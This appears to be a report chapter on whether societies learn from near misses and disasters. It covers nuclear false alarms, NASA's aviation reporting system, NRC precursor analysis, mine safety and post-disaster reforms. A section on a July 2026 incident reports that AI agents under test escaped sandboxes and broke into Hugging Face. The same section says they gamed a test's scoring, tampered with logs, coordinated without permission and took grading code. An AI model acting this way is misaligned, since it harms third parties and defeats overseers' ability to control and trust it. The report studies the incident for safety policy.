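| November 1979 | A massive Soviet attack | A training scenario had entered the live American system | A separate site for testing |
| June 1980 | Changing numbers of Soviet missiles | A faulty computer chip | Better error checks on the messages |
| September 1983 | Five American missiles | Sunlight reflected from high clouds into Soviet satellites | A cross-check with another satellite |

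In the 1983 case, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported it as a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles.

Secrecy kept countries from learning from one another's close calls. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) reports that all four submarines the Soviet Union sent towards Cuba in 1962 had authority to launch a nuclear attack without orders from Moscow. American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the submarines to the surface, without knowing that they carried nuclear torpedoes. On one submarine, the captain reportedly prepared to fire until another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, persuaded him not to. The story rests mainly on one crew member's memory. It became widely known in the West only in 2002, so the American navy could not learn from it for forty years.

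### Deterrence, a norm or luck?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. One explanation is deterrence, the fear of retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals for four decades, with large armies facing each other in Germany, but they never fought a major war against each other, as earlier great powers in similar rivalries often had. During the Cuban missile crisis, both leaders made concessions once war seemed close, and their letters show that they feared its consequences. But the long peace is weaker evidence for deterrence than it looks, because Clauset's simulations of past wars often produce an equally long quiet period by chance.

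Deterrence also cannot explain why countries held back when they had no retaliation to fear. The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949. It later lost a war in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union lost one in Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons against opponents who had none. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a norm against using nuclear weapons developed after 1945 and restrained American leaders. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered a halt to atomic bombing and told the cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1953 the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wanted to get rid of the taboo on atomic weapons, which suggests that it was already an obstacle. Tannenwald finds that officials discussing Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War treated using nuclear weapons as nearly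 unthinkable.

Leaders may also have rejected nuclear weapons because the weapons were of little use against guerrillas, or because using them would set a precedent that leaders feared others would follow. The public may not share the norm against using them. In a survey experiment published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike would save 20,000 American soldiers. About six in ten approved of the strike even when it would kill two million civilians.

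The argument that luck has helped prevent nuclear war starts from the close calls. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan studied the American nuclear forces, which seemed to be the kind of reliable organisation that La Porte and Consolini admired, and found many more dangerous incidents than their reputation suggested. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off sabotage alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm system wrongly, so the alarm that rang was the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

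*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the think tank Chatham House, lists 13 cases since 1962 in which nuclear weapons were nearly used. It concludes that individuals, often disobeying protocol, several times "saved the day" (quoted in Taipei Times, 2014). Aghlani, in an article of the same name, adds that secrecy probably hides other cases. Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the Chatham House report, has argued elsewhere that people who study these crises give too much credit to control and too little to luck.

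The argument from luck is limited because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors might still have waited for their radars to confirm it. The same incidents can also support the opposite conclusion, that training and human judgement catch errors well enough.

### What evidence could separate the explanations?

Deterrence and the norm against using nuclear weapons apply to a leader's deliberate decision to attack, while most of the close calls involved accidents or mistaken warnings. Deterrence can make accidents more likely because it requires forces that are ready to retaliate quickly. The bombers that crashed near Palomares and Thule were flying for that reason.

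Records of leaders' private discussions would help show whether deterrence or the norm against nuclear use was the main restraint. If it was deterrence, we would expect leaders to have considered nuclear use more seriously against enemies who could not retaliate. If it was the norm, we would expect them to have ruled out nuclear use against those enemies too, on moral grounds or for fear of the outcry, even when their officers thought it would work. Tannenwald's evidence points towards the norm for the United States, but includes little about other countries. Historians know far less about what Soviet leaders said in private, and almost nothing about leaders in China, Pakistan or North Korea.

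To measure luck, investigators would have to work out how many safeguards remained in each close call. At Goldsboro there was apparently one. In November 1979 there were several, because the satellites and radars all showed an empty sky. A rough sum shows how much depends on this. Suppose that each of the 13 close calls had the same independent chance of ending in nuclear use:

| Chance that one close call ends in nuclear use | Chance that all 13 end safely |
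|---|---|
| 1% | 88% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 5% |

The safe outcomes make a 20 percent chance of a nuclear explosion per incident unlikely, but they are weak evidence for choosing between 1 percent and 5 percent. At 1 percent the safeguards were fairly good, while at 5 percent at least one explosion was about as likely as not.

The 81 years without a nuclear war are no more informative, since by the 3/n rule they exclude only yearly risks above roughly 3.7 percent. As with technology B, we cannot tell from the record whether the hotline, the locks or the end of the bomber flights made war less likely. Engineers can show, however, that each removed a particular fault.

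### Arms control in 2026

Treaties have helped cut the world's nuclear arsenals from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. The last treaty restricting American and Russian long-range weapons, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

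New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits while the two sides worked out a new agreement, but President Trump turned this down, and his administration called for a wider agreement that would include China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. After the six months, a source told Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026) that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making new proposals.

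On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen for 80 minutes. They repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls these steps useful but badly insufficient, because the same countries, with Britain and France, made a stronger statement in 2022 and have held nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results. The association campaigns for disarmament, but its main factual point is that no negotiations are under way with either Russia or China.

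Even when fully in force, New START did not bound the harm of a war in the sense used here, because 1,550 warheads on each side could destroy both countries. Its more practical benefit was that inspections and regular data exchanges showed each government what the other had, so neither had to plan for the worst it could imagine. Both governments had lost most of this information three years before the treaty expired.

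### Why the nuclear case is unusual

In 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In 2026 nine have them. The main physical reason is that bomb material is scarce. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, assumes that a first bomb takes about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Making either requires large plants that are hard to hide. A small number of owners can agree on a hotline, count one another's missiles and identify who has attacked them. They could not threaten to retaliate if they couldn't identify the attacker.

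All nine owners of nuclear weapons are states that keep them under military command, so one order from Kennedy could put locks on thousands of warheads. A government that has nuclear weapons for deterrence can also achieve its aim without ever firing one. A company needs people to use its product every day, so it cannot keep failures rare by leaving the product unused.

Widely available technology has few of these features. Ransomware gangs need no rare material, and they are hard to threaten with retaliation because they often hide their identities and locations. Once a developer releases an AI model for download, anyone can copy it, and no inspector could count the copies or require a lock on all of them.

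## Can near misses replace disasters as a source of lessons?

Governments learned most of what they know about handling nuclear weapons from accidents and false alarms that stopped short of war. Airlines and nuclear power regulators deliberately collect reports of such events. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, and a precursor is an event that completes some of the steps leading to a known kind of disaster. Both are far more common than disasters and do far less harm. If people can learn the same things from them, they could make a technology safer without its worst failure ever happening.

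### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 TWA flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

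The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, agreed to pay for such a system and asked NASA to run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. NASA cannot punish pilots, so they have less to fear from reporting their mistakes to it.

Pilots also get something in return. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the FAA's policy for people who break a rule and report it. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine them or suspend their licences if:

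- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person lacks the competence to do the job
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years
- the person sent the report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

Because the policy excludes accidents, it rewards people for reporting near misses in particular.

Two analysts from a staff that includes experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics read each report within five working days. They group reports of the same event and sometimes telephone the reporter for details. They then remove the strip with the reporter's name and address and return it to the reporter, who can use it to prove to the FAA that the report exists. NASA destroys the originals and puts anonymous versions of the most useful reports in a public database.

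The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. The total has passed 2.3 million. When a report describes a continuing hazard, such as a misleading chart or a faulty navigation aid, the analysts send an alert to whoever can correct it. They have sent more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Urgent alerts go out as bulletins and the rest as notices. The analysts also discuss some alerts with the FAA in a monthly teleconference. NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. In 2023, after an alert about its taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said the area met official standards but agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might miss in bad weather.

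The number of reports is a poor measure of danger, partly because reporting is voluntary. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a page on an aviation-safety reference site, advises caution about statistics based on how often a problem appears. Reports fell by 39 percent between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, but this does not mean that each flight became safer. NASA also does not check whether reports are accurate, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. Analysts can therefore learn from the reports that a hazard exists, but not how likely it is to kill someone.

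### Counting how close a reactor came

The Three Mile Island accident also had a forerunner. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water escaped. The operators saw the water level rising on one gauge and wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling. There were no serious consequences, because the plant was running at only 9 percent power and the operators closed a second valve after about 20 minutes. The President's Commission on Three Mile Island found that the reactor's maker, Babcock & Wilcox, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had both investigated the event and disregarded warnings that operators needed clearer instructions. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had written one of these warnings 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at the company's reactors, and it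 had not told its customers. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators made the same mistake at nearly full power, and part of the core melted.

The NRC started its Accident Sequence Precursor program that summer. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) explains that the nuclear industry was well placed for this because the law already required plants to report failures of their safety systems. The NRC also has permanent inspectors at every plant who would notice a missing report, and the penalties for not reporting are severe. Almost every nuclear plant therefore complies, whereas the aviation system depends on voluntary reports.

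For each event that passes an initial screening, analysts estimate how close the plant came to core damage. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes two versions of the calculation:

- If something upset the plant, such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the conditional core damage probability. This is the chance that core damage would have followed, given what had already happened.
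- If safety equipment was broken but nobody needed it at the time, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage while the equipment was out of action.

To estimate how close a near miss came to disaster, analysts take a computer model of the plant, mark the failed parts as failed, and leave the other parts with their usual failure rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a storm cuts off outside power while one of two backup generators is under repair. If the other generator fails to start one time in 100, and the crew then fails to restore power in time one time in 10, the conditional probability of disaster is 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

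| Chance of core damage | What the NRC calls the event |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor |

The highest probability of core damage on the NRC's list of significant precursors is 4 in 10, for a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, Alabama, which started when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks. The 1977 event at Davis-Besse is rated at only 1 in 1,000, although almost the same sequence melted a core 18 months later. The most recent significant precursor dates from 2002, and most years produce only less serious ones. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 event reports, of which analysts screened out 141 and studied 24. Nine of those were precursors, and an inspection finding added a tenth.

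The same numbers can give an estimate of the accident rate. Suppose that plants run for 100 reactor-years and have ten precursors, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of core damage:

- Expected number of core-damage accidents: 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001
- Expected number per reactor-year: 0.001 / 100 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

By the 3/n rule, 100 reactor-years without an accident would rule out only accident rates above about 3 per 100 reactor-years. The precursors therefore support an estimate 3,000 times lower than the accident-free record alone could.

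Sattison reports that early versions of this sum for American reactors used 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979 and gave 23 core-damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years. The 58 precursors from 1980 and 1981 gave 1.6 per 10,000, or about one in 6,000 reactor-years. Sattison attributes the drop to more reliable equipment and extra protection. The 1980–81 rate roughly matches the worldwide rate of severe accidents since 1979, though one of those three accidents happened in a Soviet reactor very unlike the American ones. Sattison also warns against using the later reports to judge long-term trends in risk, because the NRC kept changing its models and its rules for selecting events.

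Adding up the chance of core damage from each precursor can also count the same danger twice. Suppose core damage requires two pumps to fail together, and each fails independently one time in 100. In 10,000 attempts, both will fail about once, but each pump will fail about 100 times. Each of those 200 failures counts as a precursor with a 1-in-100 chance of core damage, so the sum is two expected accidents when the true number is one.

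A more serious weakness is that a few events dominate the total risk. Two of the 74 precursors that the NRC identified between 2015 and 2024 account for about 65 percent of it. One was a windstorm that cut off outside power to the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa in 2020. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2020 Annual Report* (2021) puts the probability that it could have led to core damage at 8 in 10,000. Although precursors are common enough to count, the most serious ones are nearly as rare as accidents used to be.

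Some precursors also stay hidden for a long time. Of the 70 between 2011 and 2020 that involved faulty equipment or protection, 16 had existed for at least ten years, and seven dated from the plant's construction. The models include only the paths to core damage that somebody has thought of. Häfele made the same objection to relying on separate tests of parts.

### Do small accidents have the same causes as large ones?

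Many companies have tried to learn from minor accidents in a cruder way. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. Safety managers drew the numbers as a triangle and inferred that reducing the small accidents at the bottom would reduce the major injuries at the top in proportion.

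Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele have pointed out that nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because the original records are missing. A more basic problem is that small accidents often have different causes from large ones. Most minor injuries are cuts, sprains and bruises, while many deaths come from vehicles, falls from a height and explosions. Persuading everyone at a company to wear gloves will reduce cuts but won't prevent explosions.

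An explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers in March 2005. A panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had wrongly treated improving personal injury rates as evidence that its industrial processes were safe.

The NRC's program avoids this mistake by counting an event only if it is a step on a path to core damage. Workers' broken wrists are therefore excluded from the calculation, regardless of how many occur.

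### Mistaking a near miss for a success

Even a near miss with the right causes can teach the wrong lesson. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz examine how organisations can learn from events that have happened once or not at all. They suggest studying a single event in great detail and from several points of view, and treating things that almost happened as additional experience. But they note that when a pilot avoids a collision, this is evidence both that collisions are a danger and that pilots can avoid them.

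Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) tested how people interpret near misses. In one experiment, participants judged the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In another, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. Those who learned that earlier drives in such weather had ended safely were more willing to take the risk, although everyone was given the same odds of damage.

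NASA managers had made a similar mistake. Insulating foam had hit space shuttles on many flights without causing a disaster, and managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam broke a hole in the shuttle *Columbia*'s wing, and seven astronauts died.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks after hearing that a hazard had passed without harm, but became more careful if the account of the near miss made clear how nearly someone had been hurt. The choices were mostly hypothetical, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

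The risk of a disaster is the frequency of the first step multiplied by the chance that the remaining steps follow. Nine stuck valves at Babcock & Wilcox reactors showed that the first step was common. The nine safe outcomes were much weaker evidence about the remaining steps, since they ruled out only a chance above about 28 percent per stuck valve. Unless the company's engineers had expected valves to stick even more often than they did, they should have been more worried after the ninth incident than before the first.

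### When can a near miss stand in for a disaster?

A near miss can replace a disaster as a source of lessons if it shares steps with the disaster and somebody can estimate the odds of the remaining steps.

The flight that preceded TWA 514 met both conditions. Its crew made the same error, and only a small difference in height kept them from hitting the mountain. The Davis-Besse event also met both, because engineers knew roughly how often valves, pumps and operators fail. A cut hand in a refinery fails the first condition. The false alarms in nuclear warning systems met the first but not the second, because the remaining step was a decision to launch that no leader had ever faced.

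If a near miss meets only the first condition, people can correct the fault but cannot tell how much safer the correction has made them, as with the nuclear false alarms.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but some got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The Decoder reported that, in OpenAI's first account, the agents did this on their own to steal solutions to the test.

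OpenAI let outsiders investigate. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reprints the opening of the report, names as investigators two staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days in total at OpenAI, mostly studying the period from 7 to 13 July.

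Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours the agents had developed a way of cheating that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes communicated through an unauthorised message board. According to METR's report, about 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored, not to take the answers. At least one agent identified the activity as malicious and took no part. OpenAI later reported that on 19 July five agents had also run commands on its research computers and retrieved private grading code.

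The break-in was a real attack on Hugging Face, but it was also a precursor of a worse event in which AI agents do serious damage and their developer cannot stop them. The agents had already taken several steps towards that by coordinating without permission, leaving their isolated environment, breaking into another company and interfering with records. They had not stayed hidden for long or kept themselves running on computers beyond OpenAI's control. The event therefore meets the first condition for this kind of disaster, but it is little help with other kinds, such as someone using AI to make a pathogen.

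It does not yet meet the second condition, because nobody has reliable odds for the remaining steps. Unlike reactor engineers, developers can restart the same agent from the same point as often as they like. If they reran the July events 1,000 times in a safe copy of the environment and no agent took the next step, the 3/n rule would put the chance of that step below about 0.3 percent for that model in that setting. But an agent might behave differently in a copy, especially if it can tell that it is in one.

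The estimate would also go out of date quickly. A pump design stays in service for decades, so its failure rate remains useful. Trout and colleagues point out that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, and that risk models based on past losses will lag behind. A low failure rate measured in July might not apply to an AI model released in November.

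Six days is also a short time to explain why 700 agents joined an attack. METR has since called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the investigation. It wants investigators to trace the behaviour back to how the company trained and used the agents. Critics of the July investigation objected that OpenAI had set the terms of access. They wanted investigators to have the powers that air crash investigators have.

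Near misses in AI do not seem scarce. METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. But nobody has yet worked out how close each incident came to disaster, as the NRC does for reactor events.

### Who has to report an AI incident?

| Arrangement | What it covers | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
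| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, under the code | Mostly excluded |
| California's frontier AI law | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | One category included |
| US–China incident channel | Few public details | None announced | Unclear |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Whatever they find within the agreed scope | None | Included |

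Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines by the harm they cause, such as death, serious property damage or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Hugging Face break-in would therefore probably count under the code, but a sandbox escape that harmed nobody probably would not.

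California's law, in force since January 2026, mostly requires actual harm too. But it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tampering with logs might qualify. The developer is the first to judge whether the risk is materially higher, and has reasons to decide that it is not.

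Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents. Like the hotline of 1963, such a channel could help one government explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack, but it would give engineers few details to learn from.

Evaluators who work inside a company can see near misses that the law does not require it to report. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. These evaluators do some of the same work as the NRC's resident inspectors, but they are there at the companies' invitation and cannot impose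 penalties.

Trout and colleagues recommend requiring companies to disclose severe incidents and adding a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on the aviation system. Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation, where NASA can hide one crew among thousands by removing names and dates. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so a detailed account of what a model did might identify its maker.

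Deciding what to report is also harder. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) compares AI with nuclear safety, where countries share a standard scale for classifying incidents, and with infectious disease, where international rules require countries to notify others within a fixed time. AI incidents fit such categories poorly. For example, there is no agreed way to rate the seriousness of a model copying itself out of its developer's control and then failing to do anything further. Mengesha proposes that companies and governments file plans in advance for responding to specified scenarios, because waiting to learn from real incidents may be too slow or too dangerous. Companies might resist, since each would bear the burden of revealing its plans while everyone shared the benefit.

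## Do disasters that a society survives lead to lasting lessons?

Disasters attract attention that near misses rarely get. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland calls earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents "focusing events" because these sudden calamities make citizens and policymakers notice a problem and often press for solutions. Governments usually respond somehow, but it is much less certain that the response deals with the problem or lasts.

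### New laws and real learning

According to *Review of Lessons of Disaster* (Reiners, 2007), Birkland distinguishes a simple change of policy from learning, in which policymakers take in new knowledge. *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (Birkland, 2009) argues that many official reports on the lessons of a disaster are "fantasy documents", written to prove that somebody in authority has done something, and that they often miss the real causes.

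Birkland's main example in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* is the reform of American emergency management after the attacks of September 2001. He thinks firefighters and other emergency workers responded reasonably well to the attacks, and that the failures lay in areas such as intelligence and immigration control. Congress nevertheless moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which had no power to prevent terrorism, into the new Department of Homeland Security. Officials then paid less attention to natural hazards, and in 2005 Hurricane Katrina killed well over 1,000 people. Birkland accepts that Katrina might have overwhelmed even a better agency.

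Governments also tend to pay for prevention at the wrong time. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* describes a 1988 law that gave American states money to reduce future damage, but only after a disaster had struck them. By mid-1996 this money came to less than 2 percent of spending on disaster relief. In 1997 FEMA started Project Impact, which helped communities prepare in advance. When an earthquake did little damage in Seattle in February 2001, supporters gave the project some of the credit. The Bush administration ended it that year, calling it ineffective, and the project's supporters had little evidence that it worked because it was so new.

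A law passed soon after a disaster is weak evidence that a society has learned from it. A better test is whether the change is still in place ten or twenty years later, though a useless rule can also last for decades.

### How quickly organisations forget

*These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009), by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University (BYU), tested whether the lessons of fatal accidents fade in American coal mines, using data from 1983 to 2006. The sample included 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents, according to a BYU summary. After a fatal accident, another one at the same mine was about 85 percent less likely for two years. The benefit then faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. Madsen suggests that one reason is staff turnover, which was 37 percent a year in the industry. A minor accident reduced the chance of a fatal one by only 7 percent,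 for one year.

The 85 percent figure probably depends on very few accidents. Madsen says a typical mine has a fatal accident once in 250 years. If every mine were typical, 938 fatal accidents would be followed by only about 7.5 repeats within two years by chance (938 × 2/250), and an 85 percent reduction would leave about one. Large mines have accidents more often, so the real numbers were higher but still small.

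*Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) found a different pattern. It used data from 2000 to 2014 to track other mines in the same state after a disaster that killed at least five people. In the second year after the disaster, the rate of deaths at these mines fell by 80 percent and the rate of less serious accidents by 18 percent. Output per hour also fell by 11 percent, a loss worth about 2.5 times as much as the safety gains by standard estimates. Inspectors had not stepped up their work at these mines, so managers were probably reacting to the outcry or to a stronger sense of danger.

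But Gowrisankaran and colleagues found no significant drop in severe accidents at a mine after it had a fatal accident of its own, which is hard to reconcile with Madsen's result. They also found no measurable effect on severe accidents from the mine safety law that Congress passed in 2006, the year an explosion at the Sago mine in West Virginia killed 12 miners. Together, the two studies support the idea that mining deaths prompt a short-lived reaction, but they don't establish how large it is.

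Madsen and Vinit Desai also studied more than 4,600 rocket launches, including 426 failures, in nine countries between 1957 and 2004. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, which summarises their 2010 paper, organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail again. After a year they retained 89 percent of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34 percent of what they had learned from a success. If knowledge from a failure kept fading at 11 percent a year, 31 percent would remain after ten years and 14 percent after seventeen.

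These results may partly reflect the statistical method. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the launch study among several that predict each outcome from the running totals of past successes and failures. This method can show apparent learning from failure even when every launch has the same chance of failing and nobody learns anything. If launches are grouped by how many failures came before them, each group is a run of successes that ends with one failure, because the next launch belongs to the next group. Within a group, failure always comes after successes have piled up, so the method estimates that past successes make failure more likely. To fit the data as a whole, it must then estimate that past failures make failure less likely.

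The paper tested this on 1,000 random histories of 1,000 attempts each, with a 1 percent chance of failure on every attempt. Most of the histories showed statistically significant learning, even though the chance of failure never changed. The paper then applied a corrected method to real data on liver transplants and found no direct evidence that surgeons learned from failure. It did not reanalyse the rocket data, so Madsen and Desai may still be right, but their retention rates are too uncertain to use for planning.

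Haunschild and colleagues (2015) offer a plausible account of why lessons fade. They developed the theory from NASA's two shuttle disasters and tested it on pharmaceutical firms that introduced drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004. In this theory, a serious error makes a firm concentrate on safety, but over time this effect weakens, other goals take over, and the firm makes another serious error.

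### Five disasters after ten or twenty years

| Disaster | Main change | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|
| Seveso, 1976 | European law on chemical plants, with a shared accident database | Yes, and governments have extended it |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | An inspection body run by the nuclear industry | Yes, every US nuclear utility still belongs |
| Bhopal, 1984 | American and Indian laws on hazardous chemicals | The laws did, but India enforced them unevenly |
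| Challenger, 1986 | A new rocket joint and reforms of NASA's management | The joint did, but the old management practices returned |
| COVID-19, 2020 | A pandemic agreement and a fund for preparedness | Too early to say, but money is already short |

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects plants, collects data and shares news of problems. In Gallier's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, says it has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a yearly closed meeting at which INPO shows utility chief executives a ranking of their companies from best to worst. INPO does this even though its board consists of utility chief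 executives, who might be expected to protect one another.

INPO has made mistakes. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Inspectors from INPO and the NRC had visited the plant for years without finding the damage. The industry has had no core-damage accident since 1979, but nobody can separate INPO's effect from the effect of the NRC's stricter rules.

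*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several reactor start-ups are reluctant to join INPO. Of the nine companies in a government programme to test new reactors, only one belongs to INPO's programme for suppliers. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect plants less often. Its chair, Ho Nieh, justifies this by pointing to the industry's own strong safety culture, and calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". If the start-ups stay out, they will have fewer government inspections and none from INPO.

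Chemical safety law has lasted even longer. In July 1976, a factory near Seveso, Italy, released a cloud containing dioxin. Nobody died at the time, but nearly 200 people, mostly children, developed a severe skin disease. A European law of 1982 required companies that handled large amounts of dangerous chemicals to plan for major accidents, and required governments to report such accidents to a shared database. Governments tightened the law after Bhopal and after a 1986 warehouse fire that polluted the Rhine, and rewrote it in 1996 and 2012. The law did not prevent a 2001 explosion at a fertilizer factory in Toulouse that killed 31 people, but governments amended it in response.

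Bhopal also changed American law, though only after a second accident. In August 1985 a leak from a factory in West Virginia owned by Union Carbide, whose Indian subsidiary ran the Bhopal plant, sent more than 100 people to hospital. The next year Congress required companies to disclose the toxic chemicals they held and released, and the government still publishes the data. India passed a broad environmental law in 1986 and rules on hazardous chemicals in 1989. But in May 2020 a gas leak killed 12 people at a plastics factory in Visakhapatnam, which the company had been operating without a valid environmental clearance.

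NASA permanently fixed the physical cause of the Challenger disaster, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the organisational problems returned. A seal in a booster rocket had failed in cold weather, so engineers redesigned the joint, and shuttles flew again after 32 months. The inquiry into Challenger had also recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office but left each space centre with its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director. In the decade to 2003, the shuttle programme's budget lost 40 percent of its purchasing power. By the time Columbia broke up in February 2003, the board found, managers were again paying too little attention to unexpected behaviour in the shuttle, safety staff were again silent, and schedule pressure was again affecting decisions.

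By 2003 the US Navy had learned more from the Challenger disaster than NASA had. Its reactor programme had trained more than 5,000 people in the lessons of Challenger, while NASA had no similar training. The navy had also kept up its own reforms. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the navy set up a certification system within 54 days, and it has never lost a certified submarine.

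COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts, and far more by estimates of excess deaths. In May 2025 the member states of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement. One of the hardest questions was how countries would share samples of dangerous germs and the vaccines developed from them, and they left it to an annex that they had to adopt before any country could sign the agreement. The United States took no part and left the organisation in January 2026. An international Pandemic Fund opened in 2022 with about $1.4 billion, although its backers had estimated a shortfall of $10.5 billion a year. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

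A much smaller outbreak had a more useful result in South Korea. After the disease MERS killed 38 people there in 2015, the government changed its rules so that it could approve new diagnostic tests quickly in an emergency. It approved its first COVID-19 test about two weeks after the country's first case.

### What the lasting changes have in common

The European chemical law, INPO and the navy's system all have permanent staff, regular reporting and a lasting record of what went wrong, so the knowledge remains when people leave. NASA also had a permanent safety office, but it lacked authority over the people it was supposed to check and depended for its budget on NASA, which was short of money. A permanent body therefore also seems to need independence.

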